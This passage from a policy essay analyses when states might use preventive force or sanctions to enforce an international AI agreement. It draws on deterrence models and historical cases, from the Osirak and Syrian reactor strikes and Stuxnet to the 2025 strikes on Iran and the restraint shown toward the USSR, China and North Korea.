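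High Stakes make such mistakes more likely. Suppose the Sender would lose 30 by attacking, the attack always works, and it would lose 100 if a rival's secret programme went ahead. It should attack if it thinks the chance that the programme exists is above 30%. If it would lose 1,000 from the programme, it should attack at anything above 3%. A Sender that put the chance at 5% in each of ten countries would then attack all ten, although on average only one such suspect in twenty would have a programme. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that Vice President Dick Cheney argued similarly after September 2001, saying the government had to treat a 1% chance that terrorists were getting a nuclear weapon as a certainty.

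Large data centres are easier to see than uranium workshops, which should help deterrence. But observers can't use satellites to distinguish a prohibited training run from permitted work, so a state that obeyed an AI agreement could still fall under suspicion. A government that believed AI could cause a catastrophe would need very little suspicion to attack, and inspections would protect innocent states from such attacks.

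The theory also assumes that the stronger state would be willing to attack. If the Sender would lose 1,000 by attacking and only 100 by letting the rival's programme go ahead, it won't attack even when it can see everything, and the rival can build openly. Kocher used the theory to argue that a preventive American war against China was unlikely, because China already had nuclear weapons and would need decades of visible investment to build a navy that could rival America's. A fast, partly hidden advance in AI would be the kind of power shift he thought China could no longer make.

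### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) compiled the known attacks on nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000, along with cases in which a government seriously considered attacking. Governments were more likely to attack or consider attacking a country that they had fought before, that was highly autocratic, or whose foreign policy interests conflicted with their own. All of these make a rival's bomb more frightening, so the study supports the idea that higher Stakes push governments towards force. But because it groups actual attacks with those only considered, it is less useful for learning what stops a frightened government from going ahead.

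The best-known attacks outside a major war, including three after the study's period, had mixed results:

| Attack | The Target's response | The programme afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Israel bombs Iraq's Osirak reactor, June 1981 | No direct retaliation | Iraq started a larger, secret programme |
| The United States and Britain bomb Iraq, December 1998 | Iraq refused to let inspectors back for almost four years | No active nuclear programme, as investigators found after 2003 |
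| Israel bombs a reactor in Syria, September 2007 | Syria denied that it was a reactor and didn't retaliate | Syria didn't rebuild it |
| The Stuxnet computer virus damages Iranian centrifuges, around 2010 | Cyberattacks on American banks, according to US prosecutors | Iran replaced them and kept expanding |
| Israel and the United States bomb Iranian nuclear sites, June 2025 | Hundreds of missiles fired at Israel and some at a US base in Qatar | Heavy damage, but Iran kept its enriched uranium |

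The raid on Syria is the clearest success. Syria was building a single reactor with North Korean help and had little ability to replace it.

The raid on Iraq is the most disputed case. It destroyed a reactor that could have produced plutonium, but by one estimate Iraq's nuclear staff then grew from about 400 to about 7,000. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

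Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a virus the United States and Israel reportedly created together, as a precedent for sabotaging AI projects. It destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's main enrichment plant. Three years later Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges. The sabotage may have delayed Iran by a year or so, and a delay of that length could matter more in AI than it did for a nuclear programme.

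In June 2025, nine days after Israel began bombing Iran, American aircraft dropped fourteen of their largest bunker-busting bombs on two enrichment sites, including Fordow, which Iran had built inside a mountain. Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme. A leaked early intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer confirm where its most highly enriched uranium was. Eight months later the United States and Israel attacked again, and in December Iran was still refusing to give up the uranium.

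Bombing ended or reduced inspections in both Iraq and Iran, and uncertainty about what the Target was doing grew. Debs and Monteiro's reasoning implies that such uncertainty makes another war more likely, and another war followed in both countries. An attack on a violator's data centre could have the same effect, because the violator would have a strong reason to hide the next one.

A bomb would also have to arrive before training finished. Afterwards, the developer could have copies of the model anywhere.

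### The attacks that didn't happen

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and its leaders had good reason to fear a Soviet bomb. A few American officials and officers favoured a preventive war, but President Truman never adopted the idea. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun Western Europe in response to an attack. American intelligence also expected the first Soviet test in the early 1950s, so the test in August 1949 came as a surprise.

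In the early 1960s, President Kennedy took the prospect of a Chinese bomb seriously enough to explore joint action with the Soviet Union. In July 1963 his envoy, Averell Harriman, raised the subject in Moscow, but Nikita Khrushchev wasn't interested. American officials also studied air strikes and covert sabotage. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, although spy satellites had shown that a test was near. China tested its bomb a month later.

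China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but it had a huge army and had fought the United States to a standstill in Korea. Officials also doubted that they had found every facility, and a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb wouldn't change the balance of power enough to justify an attack. Johnson may therefore have held back because he thought an attack was too dangerous or China's bomb was less threatening than Kennedy had feared.

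The 1994 North Korean nuclear crisis separates the two explanations better. The Clinton administration thought a North Korean bomb was dangerous enough that it prepared plans to strike the country's main nuclear complex. The American commander in South Korea estimated that a full war could kill up to a million people and cost the United States more than $100 billion, or about 1.4% of its GDP. Clinton chose to negotiate. North Korea was poor and probably had at most one or two bombs, but its artillery could reach Seoul.

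So high stakes led governments to attack Iraq, Syria and Iran, but not the Soviet Union, China or North Korea, which could do more harm in return. Iran is a partial exception, since it could fire missiles at Israel and disrupt shipping, but Israel and the United States still attacked it after Israel had badly weakened Iran's allies and air defences in 2024.

### A violator with nuclear weapons

The leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. Tan calculates how valuable a prize has to be before a first strike on a nuclear rival is worthwhile. With *π* as the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal, *D* as the damage from retaliation and *I* as the cost of attacking, the prize must exceed

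[*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / *π*

If *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, the prize has to be worth more than 122 if the strike has a 90% chance of success, and more than 9,100 if it has a 10% chance. Tan thinks an AI race lacks this restraint, because the loser couldn't strike back against a rival with AGI. But both sides can still retaliate until the project is finished, and an attacker has to consider that.

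A government that held the dominance belief would dispute the assumption in Tan's formula that waiting is safe. Suppose it rates the harm from losing the AI race at 100 and from nuclear war at 1,000, and that a strike on the rival's data centres has an 80% chance of working. Ignoring the strike's other downsides, it should accept up to about an 8% risk of nuclear war. If it rated the harm from losing the race at 500, it should accept up to 40%.

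*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it is hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war over seemingly harmless activity by a nuclear-armed rival. But it suggests that they might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, especially if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find a rival's missile submarines or stop its missiles, which would remove the threat of retaliation that has kept nuclear powers from attacking each other.

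Kennedy's choice in 1962 suggests that a government facing such high stakes might still stop short of preventive force. Many of his advisers wanted to bomb the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, but he chose a naval blockade and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

### Do sanctions look cheap next to a war?

European governments made a similar choice over Iran in January 2012. Israel was threatening to bomb Iran's nuclear sites, and the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, called for much tougher sanctions to avoid a war. Three days later the EU agreed to ban Iranian oil. McCormack and Pascoe's model predicts this, since a Sender that would otherwise fight should pay more for measures that make fighting unnecessary. But the oil ban was a modest cost for Europe, so it doesn't show that fear of war would make a government accept a loss of several per cent of GDP.

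Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost the US 6.7% of GDP in the first year, twice the cost of a blockade. In principle, a Sender that was sure it would otherwise fight such a war should accept any sanctions that cost less and worked as well.

The comparison favours sanctions only when the Sender could realistically use force but would lose a lot by doing so. Against a weak violator, force may look like the easier option. Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor in one night, while sanctions on North Korea have lasted twenty years. Most Senders would not believe their own threat to attack China or the United States, so they would compare sanctions with doing nothing or racing. Fear of war would probably raise Cost tolerance most among third countries that expected a superpower to attack if sanctions failed, as the Europeans expected Israel to.

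Making force the most severe penalty can also change how the Target interprets the milder ones. North Korea said in June 1994 that it would treat UN sanctions as an act of war. If a violator of an AI agreement saw a chip embargo as the first stage of an attack, it would have a reason to disperse its chips, hide its project and finish it quickly.
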